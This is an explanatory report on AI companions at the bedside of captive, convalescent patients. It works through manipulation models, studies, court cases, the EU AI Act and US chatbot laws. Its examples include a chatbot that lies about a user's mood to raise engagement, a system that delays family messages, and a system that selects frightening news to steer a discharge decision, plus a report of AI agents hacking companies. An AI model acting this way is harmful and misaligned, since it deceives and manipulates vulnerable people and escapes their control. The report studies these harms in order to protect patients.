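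In the model, x is set here to 0.6. The user gets x points for each evening when she is fine and does something else, and 1 − x points, or 0.4, for each evening when she needs support and gets it.

No information: 70 × 0.6 = 42 points

Lying chatbot: 30 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.6 = 42 points

Honest chatbot: 30 × 0.4 + 70 × 0.6 = 54 points

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies increase engagement without leaving users worse off. That is true compared with having no chatbot. But they treat a chatbot that always tells the truth as if it gave the user no information. By their own payoffs, an honest chatbot would leave her 12 points better off, and the lies cancel out that entire gain.

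The result also depends on the user knowing how often the chatbot lies. If she believed everything it said, it could tell her every evening that she was low. She would then talk to it on all 100 evenings and score only 12 points, far fewer than with no chatbot. The model leaves out attachment and any harm from hearing night after night that she is unhappy.

Pahuja and colleagues find that a chatbot has to lie less to people who judge their own mood fairly accurately. If a patient writes down how she feels before her evening conversation with the system, she and the nurse who reads her notes can check the system's assessment against that record.

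## When a convalescent person cannot refuse the content

A patient can check a chatbot against her own notes only if she is well enough to write them, and the notes help only if she can stop listening when the chatbot is wrong. In the first weeks after hip surgery, she may be unable to do either. Most people in the trials of persuasion and companionship were healthy volunteers who could close the chat window. To apply those results to her, we need to know how a chatbot's effects change when the patient cannot stop listening.

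### What captivity changes

A chatbot that repeats its advice too often risks losing users, because someone at home who tires of it can put the phone down. A convalescent patient can't get away from a bedside system, so it can suggest a longer stay five times a day for three weeks without losing a user. The large persuasion trials measured the effect of a single conversation, so we can't learn from them whether the hundredth suggestion would add to the effect of the first, do nothing or make the patient more resistant.

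The clinic's reason for keeping the system on is weaker than it seems, because detecting a fall requires a microphone or some other sensor, but a loudspeaker only for alarms. The clinic could turn off the music, news and conversation and leave the monitoring running. The patient can't refuse the content largely because the same device serves as both safety monitor and companion.

She also has few other sources of information. At home, a neighbour who had the same operation might tell her how to manage the stairs. In the clinic, the system reads her the news and passes on her messages, and at 3 a.m. it may be the only voice she hears. If she doubts something it has told her, her easiest way to check is to ask it again.

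Refusal can feel risky to a patient who depends on the system for care. If the system that suggests another week of convalescence also calls the nurse when she needs the toilet, she may worry that disagreeing will mean slower help, even though nobody has threatened this. A call button that works without the system would remove much of this worry.

Pain, strong painkillers and lack of sleep make it harder to weigh up an argument, and delirium can make it impossible. Delirium is a state of confusion that develops quickly and comes and goes. Under a standard test, the confusion assessment method, a patient has delirium if she shows this pattern, can't hold her attention, and has either disorganised thinking or an altered level of consciousness. *A Protocol-Driven, Bedside Digital Conversational Agent to Support Nurse Teams* (Bott, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) reports that delirium can affect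 as many as half of hospitalised older adults. A patient who discusses her discharge sensibly at 11 a.m. may be unable to follow the same conversation that night. She may still respond to a worried tone of voice, so delirium probably weakens honest arguments more than it weakens emotional pressure.

When a patient can't decide, a relative or another surrogate may consent for her. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement. Kolbe, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Video Worth a Thousand Words?*, cite research showing that surrogates and patients generally agree poorly about medical decisions. Surrogates may also accept the default option because doing so makes them feel less responsible. If a consent form has "companion features" already ticked, a tired daughter will probably leave the box ticked.

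Consent to monitoring also isn't consent to persuasion. A daughter who signs a form so that somebody will notice if her mother falls hasn't agreed to let the system talk her mother into anything. In this case the daughter wants her mother to stay another week, so she shouldn't be the only one deciding what the system may recommend about going home.

### Why silence looks like approval

A recommender learns what people dislike largely from what they skip and when they leave. A user who can't leave may also find skipping too much trouble, so the system can wrongly count the lack of these signals as enjoyment.

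In an invented example, a listener likes half of the songs a recommender plays. At home she skips 80% of the songs she dislikes and 10% of those she likes, so out of 100 songs she finishes 45 she likes and 10 she dislikes. In the clinic she is often drowsy and has to ask aloud for another song, so she skips only 5% of the songs she dislikes and 2% of those she likes.

Liked songs among those played to the end, at home: 45 ÷ (45 + 10) = 82%

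Liked songs among those played to the end, in the clinic: 49 ÷ (49 + 47.5) = 51%

When a patient in a clinic cannot skip a song, hearing it to the end is hardly evidence that she likes it. A recommender trained on people at home, where finishing a song is good evidence of liking it, would still put the chance that she likes it at 82%.

The error grows when the recommender generalises. Suppose that the listener either likes or dislikes sad songs, that both are equally likely at first, and that she reacts to each song independently. After three sad songs without a skip, a recommender using the figures from home would be 99% sure that she likes them:

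0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.99

With the clinic's figures, the correct answer is 52%. The recommender will now play more sad songs, which she will also not skip.

A developer can avoid this by treating an unskipped song as missing data unless the listener could easily have skipped it. The clinic can also measure the problem by having a nurse or the system ask the patient, after randomly chosen songs, whether she liked them, and counting how many she disliked but let play. The system should regularly offer silence as a choice, since no ranking of songs can show that she would prefer none.

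### An avatar on three hospital wards

In a 2019 study, Bott and colleagues tested the Care Coach avatar, a companion in the form of an animated dog or cat on a tablet, on 95 hospital patients over 65 in Queens, New York. Staff elsewhere watched and listened through the tablet and typed what the animal said. Software guided them through set tasks, such as telling a confused patient where she was or asking whether she needed the toilet. The avatar also chatted, played music and showed pictures, and it could display hearts and tears.

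Whether patients got an avatar depended on their ward rather than random assignment. Forty-one patients on two wards had one throughout their stay, which averaged about four days. Fifty-four patients on a third ward had no avatar, but a research assistant visited them for about 15 minutes a day. Nurse managers chose whom to refer to the study, and the company that made the avatar was one of the institutions behind it.

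| Measure | Avatar wards | Comparison ward |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium at the start | 12 of 29 patients (41%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Delirium at discharge | 1 of 40 (3%) | 3 of 51 (6%) |
| Loneliness, from 3 to 9 | 4.98 falling to 3.76 | 4.72 falling to 4.35 |
| Depression, from 0 to 15 | 4.20 falling to 4.02 | 4.19 falling to 3.87 |
| Falls per 1,000 patient days | Down 82% on one ward, 33% on the other | Up 86% |

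Delirium fell sharply in the avatar group, but that group started with about three times the comparison group's rate and so had much more room to improve. Delirium also often clears up as the underlying illness improves. At discharge, one patient with an avatar had delirium, compared with three without, a difference too small to tell us much. The researchers tested the change within each group but did not compare the two changes directly.

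The result for loneliness is better evidence, because the groups started with similar levels of loneliness and the analysis adjusted for each patient's starting level. But the avatar's operators spent an average of 61 minutes a day observing and engaging with each patient, about four times as long as the daily visit. An hour of human company might have worked as well or better. Depression did not clearly differ between the groups.

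The figures for falls are weak evidence of the avatars' effect because they cover everyone on each ward, including people who weren't in the study. Each ward had about 32 patients on an average day, or nearly 2,900 patient days in three months. Even if all 41 patients with avatars had been on the same ward, they would have accounted for only about 164 of those patient days, or 6%. The avatars could not have cut a ward's falls by 82% unless those patients had been having most of the falls.

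Research assistants in the study visited each patient every day to confirm that the avatar was working and within view. This makes sense in a trial, because patients had to be able to see the avatar for it to be tested, and they or their proxies had consented. On an ordinary ward, a patient might turn the tablet away to avoid the avatar, and a nurse following the same routine would turn it back.

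Patients could also ask the avatar for privacy, as long as this still allowed the safety monitoring that the healthcare provider or proxy required. Staff started the video and sound about 71 times a day, or once every 20 minutes, day and night. The animal avatar visibly woke each time, which at least let the patient know someone was watching. But a relative or the hospital could override a request for privacy, so it gave the patient much less control than an off switch would.

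### Televisions, robots and dementia care

A simpler system can also hold a patient's attention. In Hallock (2017), *Interactive Patient Systems Can Help Activate Patients*, an executive of a company that sells bedside television systems describes one at a children's hospital in Chicago. Forty-five minutes after a child receives pain medicine, a question about pain appears on the screen and stays there for 15 minutes. The answers go into the medical record and can help nurses treat the pain, which is a good reason to interrupt what the child is watching. The same feature could show an advertisement or a reminder about going home for just as long.

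The hospital's satisfaction scores for pain rose from 75% to 83%, but without a comparison group we can't attribute the rise to the television. Hallock also reports that 77% of patients in a Kentucky hospital group used its system for health education, but use is weak evidence of interest when a patient is lying in front of the only screen in the room.

ElliQ, a talking robot that looks like a desk lamp, is made for older people who live alone. It starts conversations and gives advice unprompted. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces and analyses the code of ethics of the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics. The code describes ElliQ's unprompted recommendations as "often trusted and followed". This is the company's description rather than a measured effect, but in it the company openly admits that the robot influences its users.

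The code contains several protections that a hospital could copy. The robot must not pretend to be human or use its relationship with the user to sell extra products. It must also encourage contact with other people and limit how often it approaches the user each day, though the code doesn't specify a limit. When a relative suggests a goal, such as walking more, the robot presents it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees.

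Some of these protections would weaken in a clinic. Under the code, the user's wishes should govern unprompted advice "when possible", and health professionals can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. At a bedside, health professionals set nearly every goal. ElliQ's users are also at home, where they can leave the room.

Berlinger and colleagues' August 2026 preprint is based on the company's documents, and two of its seven authors work for the company, one as chief executive. It shows what the company says it wants the robot to do. To find out whether the robot does it, somebody would have to count how often it approaches users and record what happens when they say no.

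People with dementia have used simpler companions for years. PARO, which resembles a baby seal, and the Joy for All robotic cats and dogs are meant to calm anxiety without drugs, often in care homes. Newer companions that talk are riskier because they can make claims and suggestions. Bott and colleagues mention an earlier study in which older people with mild cognitive impairment used the Care Coach avatar at home. The researchers, Demiris and others, reported better cognition and social support and fewer symptoms of depression.

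Disclosure protects people with dementia less than it protects others. ElliQ reminds users that it is a robot, especially if they seem confused, but someone who forgets the reminder within five minutes may spend most of the day believing something else. Staff can't rely on a patient's agreement from last month. They have to watch how the patient reacts now, and treat turning away, pushing the device aside or becoming agitated as a refusal. The Care Coach study excluded patients who wandered, behaved aggressively or couldn't communicate, so the people who most need this attention may be missing from the research.

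None of these studies tested whether a system manipulates captive patients. The hospital study looked for benefits, and Akbulut, Sabour, Shen and their colleagues tested manipulation on volunteers who could leave. The danger to a patient who can't leave is therefore an inference from how these systems work and how they affect other people. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't support a numerical estimate of the danger.

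Researchers could study some effects of captivity without deceiving anyone. With patients' consent, they could randomly assign them to a system that may start conversations or one that speaks only when spoken to, and give both groups a working off switch. They could then compare how the groups slept, whom they consulted about going home, and how often they silenced the system.

### Two views of a right not to listen

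American courts faced a similar problem when a transport company put radios on Washington's streetcars and buses in the late 1940s. The programmes were about 90% music, and the rest was announcements and advertising. The D.C. Circuit sided with the passengers who objected in an early ruling, *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951), and noted that the radio station had advertised a "guaranteed audience".

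The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952). The majority held that people have less privacy on a public vehicle than at home, and that one objector could not override most passengers' preference and the regulator's judgement. Nobody had made a substantial claim that the company was broadcasting objectionable propaganda.

The regulator had relied partly on a survey in which 93.4% of passengers were "not opposed" to the radio. That figure combined the 76.3% who were in favour with the 17.1% who didn't care or didn't know. The interviewers then asked the 6.6% who disliked the idea whether they would object even if most passengers wanted it, which reduced the firm opposition to 3%. They also held the interviews on vehicles with radios, so they missed anyone who had started walking to work to avoid the noise. A clinic would make much the same mistake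 if it counted every patient who hadn't complained as satisfied.

Justice Douglas dissented, calling the passengers a captive audience because most of them had no practical alternative. He thought a benign purpose made no difference, since a company or government that can force people to hear music can later force them to hear politics. Justice Black would have allowed the music but not news, speeches or propaganda. Justice Frankfurter took no part because he felt too strongly about the practice, as one of its victims.

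The U.S. Supreme Court gave the individual's wishes much more weight in *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department* (1970). A federal law let people who received an advertisement they considered sexually provocative order the sender to stop writing to them. The recipient alone decided what was provocative, so they could use the law even against a dry goods catalogue. The Court upheld the law, holding that "no one has a right to press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient". The recipient also did not have to keep checking whether the sender's later mail had become acceptable.

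The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. In *Pollak*, the Court decided that the Constitution did not forbid the radios, without saying whether they were a good idea. In *Rowan*, it decided that Congress could give people the power to refuse. It also distinguished the home from public places, where people often have to put up with unwanted sound.

A patient's room is more like a home than a streetcar in the respects that mattered to the judges. She sleeps there for weeks, and if she has the room to herself, nobody else there wants the music. On a shared ward somebody might, but headphones would settle most disputes. *Rowan* is therefore the better guide for a clinic, and it suggests that a patient who says "no more news" shouldn't have to say it again when the system finds a more cheerful bulletin.

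In *Madsen v. Women's Health Ctr., Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits on noise from protesters outside an abortion clinic, accepting a Florida court's concern for patients held "captive" by medical circumstance. It struck down a ban on images that patients could see from inside, because the clinic could draw its curtains more easily than a patient could plug her ears. A bedside system likewise needs stricter limits on sound than on pictures, especially at night.

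These cases offer arguments for a patient but do not by themselves establish a right against a private clinic. The constitutional provisions in *Pollak* restrict the government, and the Court considered them because a public regulator had approved the radios. *Captive Audience*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, adds that courts have applied the captive-audience doctrine mainly to homes and that it has not had a prominent influence on free-speech law.

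### Three decisions at the bedside

Three invented cases concern the limits of what a clinic may do for a patient's good. In the first, a message arrives at 9 p.m. that the patient's sister has had a stroke. The patient has a fever and is confused, so an AI system withholds the message until the patient is stable. In the second, the system plays messages from the patient's daughter only after the patient has done her leg exercises. In the third, the patient's physiotherapist thinks she is overconfident about going home early. On the evening before they discuss it, the system reads her two news reports about older people who fell alone at home, then asks how she will manage the stairs.

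The six questions for judging an influence give different answers in each case.

| Question | Holding back bad news | Messages after exercises | Raising worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes, unless the system denies having news | Yes | Each report is, but the overall impression may not be |
| Is it open? | No | Yes, if the system explains the rule | No |
| Does it engage reasons? | It may wait until she can use them | No, the message has no bearing on her hip | It presents reasons on one side only |
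| Whose goal is it? | Hers, or the staff's wish for a quiet night | The clinic's | The physiotherapist's |
| Can she decline? | Not while she doesn't know | Only by giving up the message | She can still go home, but she can't avoid the reports |
| Would she endorse it? | Many people would, but some would not | Perhaps, if she had made the rule | Probably not |

### Holding back bad news

The best argument for waiting is that a delirious patient can't take the news in. She may hear that her sister is ill, forget it and hear it again as if for the first time. In the morning she could ask questions and decide whether to ring her nephew. Waiting may therefore protect her reasoning, which most manipulation weakens. Families make the same choice when they wait until after breakfast to tell somebody about a death.

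But "stable" has no clear end, and a ward is easier to run when its patients are calm. In *Pollak*, streetcar and bus operators similarly told the regulator that music improved passengers' moods and made the operators' work easier. Doctors have also changed their views on withholding the truth. Berlinger and colleagues note that the American Medical Association adopted its code of ethics in 1847 but did not specify honesty towards patients as a duty until the 1980s.

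A short delay in telling the patient is justified if a doctor or nurse makes the decision and sets a time to review it, such as 8 a.m. The system shouldn't decide alone, because it can't examine her and may have a reason to keep her happy. If her sister is likely to die overnight, the patient could lose her last chance to speak to her sister, so staff should try to tell the patient whenever she is lucid. If she asks whether there is any news, the system must not say no. It can say that it will ask a nurse to come and talk to her, and then do so.

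Bad news about her own hip is different if she has to make a decision that depends on it. Suppose a scan shows a problem on Wednesday and she has to choose on Thursday whether to go home. If the staff hold back the result until Friday, she will make the choice without information she needs. They should postpone the decision until she has the result.

The clinic can avoid some of this guesswork by asking her on admission whether she would want to be woken for bad news. Some people would rather know at once, whatever state they are in.

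### Making family messages a reward

A clinician could argue that the second rule is open and serves a good purpose. Patients who stay in bed lose strength, and many people reward themselves in the same way, such as by saving an episode of a favourite series for the exercise bike. She waits an hour at most for her messages and can still listen to all of them.

The messages already belong to her. An offer gives someone something extra for doing what you want, while a threat takes away something they would otherwise have had. If the system handled messages normally, her daughter's message would reach her at once, so the clinic has taken it away and is making her earn it back. She still has a choice, but if she is lonely enough, the arrangement comes close to coercion.

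The rule also works worst when she most needs company. On a day when pain keeps her from exercising, she would hear nothing from her family. A message might also be urgent or relevant to her treatment, like her daughter's suggestion of a second medical opinion. ElliQ's code instead requires the robot to create opportunities for contact with other people without making the user earn them.

The clinic should not impose this rule, even openly. It could accept the rule if the patient proposes it herself when she is thinking clearly, can cancel it just by saying so, and still gets urgent messages immediately. A better plan would be for her daughter to ring after physiotherapy and ask how it went. That would give the patient something to look forward to without anyone having to withhold anything from her.

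### Raising worry before a decision

The physiotherapist may be right that the patient is overconfident. People who feel well in a level room with a rail beside the bed can easily forget what stairs are like. Figures about falls might not move the patient, but a story about a real person could help her imagine the danger. If the risk is real, some fear is appropriate, and keeping her cheerful would also mislead her.

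Kolbe and colleagues discuss a fictional doctor who reasons in much the same way. An 80-year-old woman is gravely ill, and her family, who cannot visit, want aggressive treatment to continue. The doctor proposes video calls when she is in distress or having her wounds dressed, and none when she is asleep or relaxed, so that the family will understand how ill she is. Kolbe and colleagues accept that seeing her could help the family decide, but they consider the plan arguably manipulative because the doctor would choose what the family sees to get the decision he wants, and use its emotional effect to pressure them.

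The news reports in the third case have the same faults. The system selects only reports of bad outcomes, times them for the evening before the discussion and conceals why. The patient also can't learn from two reports how often people like her fall. This is manipulation, and the physiotherapist's good intentions don't justify it, because she could use an honest method. The verdict would be the same if a clinic that needed the bed had the system read the patient cheerful stories about people who went home early.

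The physiotherapist can take the patient to a practice staircase and explain her worry about how the patient will manage at home. If the patient struggles, the patient has good reason to be afraid. If the patient climbs it easily, the physiotherapist may have to change her own mind. The news reports would frighten the patient whether or not she could manage the stairs.

Kolbe and colleagues recommend similar openness with video calls. Staff should explain why they want to show something and warn people that it may affect them strongly. Staff should also make such calls routine, even when no difficult decision is pending, so that a call doesn't become a tool for changing someone's mind. A bedside system can follow the same principle by choosing the evening's news the same way before a discharge discussion as on any other night.

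### Asking in lucid hours

A ward can start by asking the patient what she wants from the system, at a time of day when she is usually clear-headed and after a short check for delirium. A staff member should ask, because the system would be asking about its own role. The questions should be specific: whether the system may start conversations, what news she wants to hear, what it should do with bad news at night, and which goals it may encourage.

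Staff should ask her again a few days later, because her condition and her opinion of the system will have changed. If her answers differ, the later one should normally count, as long as she was lucid both times and the system hasn't been arguing for the change. On a ward with 30 patients, spending ten minutes with each patient twice a week would take ten hours of staff time a week. That is a substantial amount, though staff could ask some of the questions during ordinary rounds.

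If the patient has a surrogate, staff should ask the surrogate what the patient would have wanted, not whether the surrogate minds. Kolbe and colleagues also recommend seeking the patient's own assent where possible. A confused patient may be unable to agree to a companion, but she can still show that she dislikes it. When she recovers, staff should ask her to confirm or cancel whatever the surrogate accepted.

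A sensible rule would require a competent decision to turn the companion on, but only a wish to turn it off. Turning it off by mistake usually does little harm, since somebody can offer to turn it back on in the morning. A delirious patient may turn off the voice that tells her where she is, but staff or volunteers can tell her in person, and the evidence for human help is stronger. Bott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 14 studies showing that programmes for hospitalised older people reduced delirium and falls. Trained volunteers in these programmes commonly help with orientation, movement and sleep.

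### A real off switch

An off switch gives the patient a real choice only if she can reach it, it works at once, and she loses nothing else by using it. The system shouldn't ask her to confirm or hint that it had more to tell her. Apart from safety alarms, it should stay silent until she turns it on again. Her call button, fall detection and family messages have to keep working, even if a nurse or an ordinary phone must deliver the messages.

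Physical weakness is not a good reason to leave out the switch. Hallock describes paralysed veterans in Florida who sip and puff through a tube to control a bedside system that dims the lights, adjusts their beds and calls nurses. A woman with a healing hip can press a button on a cord or say a single word.

A patient needs separate controls for silencing the system and for stopping it from listening. When she tells it to be quiet, she may think it has also stopped listening. If the clinic has to keep a microphone on for safety, staff should tell her and explain who can hear the sound, whether anyone keeps a recording, and when monitoring will end. They should also check whether a sensor that doesn't record speech would be enough.

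Staff can test the switch without a patient. One person turns the companion off in an empty room, another imitates a fall, and they check that the alarm still sounds. They then leave the system alone overnight and check whether it tries to restart a conversation. The ward should repeat the test after every software update.

### A log of what she heard and missed

A transcript doesn't show what the system left unsaid, which may be the most important evidence. A useful log lists every item with the time it arrived, the time the patient heard it, and any rule or request that delayed it. It also records the songs and news reports that the system considered but left out, at least for the days around an important decision.

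Imagine her daughter sends 20 messages in two weeks. Fifteen are about the garden and the grandchildren, and the system typically delivers them within 4 minutes. The other five mention a second medical opinion and typically take 3 hours. No single delay would look suspicious, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as all five arriving during naps. But the clinic should ask the vendor for that explanation, and a reviewer who had only the transcript could not have known to ask.

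The log will contain private family matters, so most reviews should use times, topics and reasons for delay without the full messages. The patient should be able to see the log and decide which relatives may see it. Her daughter could use it to check that her own messages arrived, but has no automatic right to know how often her mother asked the system about her.

### A named person to complain to

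The patient needs someone to complain to who doesn't work for the vendor or provide her daily care, since she may fear offending her nurses. A card by the bed should give that person's name, photograph and phone number. She must be able to reach them without going through the system, so that it isn't passing on complaints about itself.

This person needs the authority to silence the companion the same day, before anyone knows what went wrong. They should also take complaints from confused patients seriously. A patient who says the dog on the screen is hiding her letters may be delirious, but the log may still show that the companion has been holding back her daughter's messages.

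A low number of complaints or skipped songs doesn't prove that patients are content. The named person should visit a random selection of patients each week and ask whether the system has done anything they didn't like and whether they know how to turn it off. The ward should treat any patient who can't show how to turn it off as having no off switch.

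## Setting limits by law and design

A hospital ward can give patients an off switch and someone to complain to, but it can't change how a vendor trains its model, and the next clinic may buy the same system without the switch. Laws and developers' own rules have a wider effect. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulation by AI systems, while American states have mostly required companion chatbots to carry warnings and respond safely when users talk about suicide. The design of the system has to address what these laws don't cover.

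### The two bans in the AI Act

Article 5(1) of the Act contains two bans on manipulation, one based on the methods a system uses (point (a)) and the other on the people it exploits (point (b)). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain both bans condition by condition. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

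Point (a) applies when somebody sells, deploys or uses an AI system and three further conditions hold.

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
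3. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough to include systems that learned manipulative techniques from training data or because people rated the results highly, even though the word suggests that somebody must intend to manipulate. A vendor whose system had learned to play sad songs and delay family messages therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody planned this. If the manipulation is incidental, however, the provider can avoid the ban by taking appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

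Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. The ban can therefore reach an open guilt trip, which Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation leaves out.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A model that gets a fact wrong may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users about its limits and built in safeguards. But the European Commission restricts this exception to systems that are neither intended for nor used in sensitive settings such as health, so a clinic probably can't rely on it.

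To meet the second condition, an authority has to show that the technique is likely to have more than a minor influence on behaviour. It doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour actually changed. Normally it considers how an average member of the affected group would react. If the manipulation is highly personalised, it can consider the particular person instead, which matters when a system knows that one patient is afraid of falling.

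### Illness is not a listed vulnerability

Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm apply too, but nobody has to show that the system appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the people this ban protects may already be less able to make one.

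The list doesn't include illness. Disability covers long-term impairments, so a hip injury that heals within a few months probably doesn't qualify, although one that never heals might. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely.

A woman of 74 may be protected because of her age. The guidelines mention that some older people have reduced cognitive capacity, and give the example of an assistive robot that forces older people into activities and seriously damages their mental health. But her vulnerability has to result from her age. If a system exploits confusion caused by strong painkillers, its operator could argue that a patient of 40 on the same dose would be just as confused.

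That younger patient would have to rely on point (a), which can cover the exploitation of other weaknesses if all its conditions hold. The EU had a chance to extend the list when it amended Article 5 in July 2026. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) describe the changes as a response to AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and don't mention patients' vulnerability to manipulation.

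### Lawful persuasion and medical treatment

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes in terms close to the six questions for judging an influence. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system must be open about its aims and how it works, give accurate and relevant information, and leave people able to weigh that information and decide freely.

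Under the guidelines, consent can make even subliminal methods acceptable. A language course may use them if the learner knows about them and freely agrees. The guidelines do not allow a system to secretly read shoppers' emotions and offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

Recital 29 also protects lawful medical practice. Under the guidelines, clinicians may use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if they follow the law and medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. This could cover cheerful music before physiotherapy if the patient has agreed to it as part of her rehabilitation, but it wouldn't cover steering her towards an early discharge because the clinic needs her bed, since that isn't treatment.

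The reference to legal representatives is a problem if the representative is a daughter who wants her mother to stay another week. The clinic would need someone without a stake in the outcome to review the daughter's consent.

### What the harm condition leaves out

Most everyday manipulation does not meet the third condition, significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Temporary discomfort usually does not qualify, though short-term effects may if they recur.

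The guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. Another is a companion designed to seem human so that people use it more, as long as it doesn't foster unhealthy dependence or use other manipulative practices likely to do serious harm. Both resemble parts of the bedside system.

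The conditions give the following rough results for invented cases at the bedside.

| What the system does | Technique or vulnerability | Affected behaviour | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a statistic about falls at 3 a.m. to sell a stairlift | Deception that plays on fear | Buying the stairlift | Depends on its price and her savings |
| Reads out two reports of falls before a discharge discussion | Selective and hidden | Staying another week | Doubtful |
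| Plays sad songs and delays messages because this increases use | Possibly manipulative, even if unplanned | Talking to the system more | Possible if her low mood is severe or lasting |
| Withholds family messages until she exercises | Open, but hard to resist | Exercising when she would rather rest | Possible if she is isolated or gets hurt |
| Plays cheerful music before physiotherapy without saying why | Hidden, but disputed | Attending the session | Unlikely |

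In the report's terms, the Act bans process harm only where serious outcome harm is present or likely. The patient could object to all five practices and have a good case under the Act against one or two of them.

The European Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also expects a material effect on each person affected. A playlist that very slightly lowers every patient's mood would not qualify, however many clinics used it. A playlist that badly affects a few patients and has no effect on the rest might qualify if the effect lasted. Because the average change could be the same in both cases, an authority would need results for individual patients to tell them apart.

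Other laws fill part of the gap. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices whether or not they cause significant harm, so the stairlift pitch would probably be illegal even if the lift were cheap. Consumer law helps less when nothing is for sale, such as when a system discourages a patient from seeking a second opinion.

### Who enforces the bans

The two bans have applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

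The AI Office supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. A clinic that buys a system from an unrelated vendor therefore answers to its national authority, even if the AI Office supervises the vendor.

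Some countries were slow to prepare. Member states had to name a national contact point by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list in March 2026 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

The manipulation bans still seem largely untested, and the first enforcement steps concerned other problems. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which asked developers about model security, outside evaluations and training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). In October, it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

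Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, so a patient's daughter could complain on her behalf. A company that breaks the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may risk less than a private one.

The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, including requirements for record-keeping and human oversight, will take effect later. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those embedded in products. Even then, the rules may cover the bedside system's fall detector but not its companion, because the 2026 amendments narrow the definition of a safety component and exclude functions that only assist users or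 add convenience.

### American rules on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and give further protection to users they know are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break.

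Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that users therefore don't have to wait for a regulator to act. An earlier draft of the law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by whether it remembers earlier conversations and asks unprompted questions about feelings. The companion must tell users at the start of an interaction, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. It must also respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

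Neither law contains a general ban on manipulating adults. A bedside AI companion could give every required notice on time and still tell a patient that her physiotherapist will be terribly disappointed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. A year later it confirmed a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, but gave no details and announced no violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC's powers generally don't cover non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals, but they do cover companies that sell to those organisations.

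So far, lawsuits and privacy law have produced more visible results than rules on manipulation. Mills reports that by August 2026, AI companion companies had settled five wrongful-death cases and one had been fined €5 million. Italy's privacy regulator imposed the fine on the maker of Replika, partly for inadequate age checks.

### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and how it responds when a model reaches them. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. A system that persuaded every patient in one clinic to buy an unnecessary stairlift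 would fall far below the threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that apply to ordinary conversations. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. It also tells models not to flatter users or always agree with them.

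The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows them to influence people through evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. Operators can customise the model but can't tell it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or threats. The constitution also aims for people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

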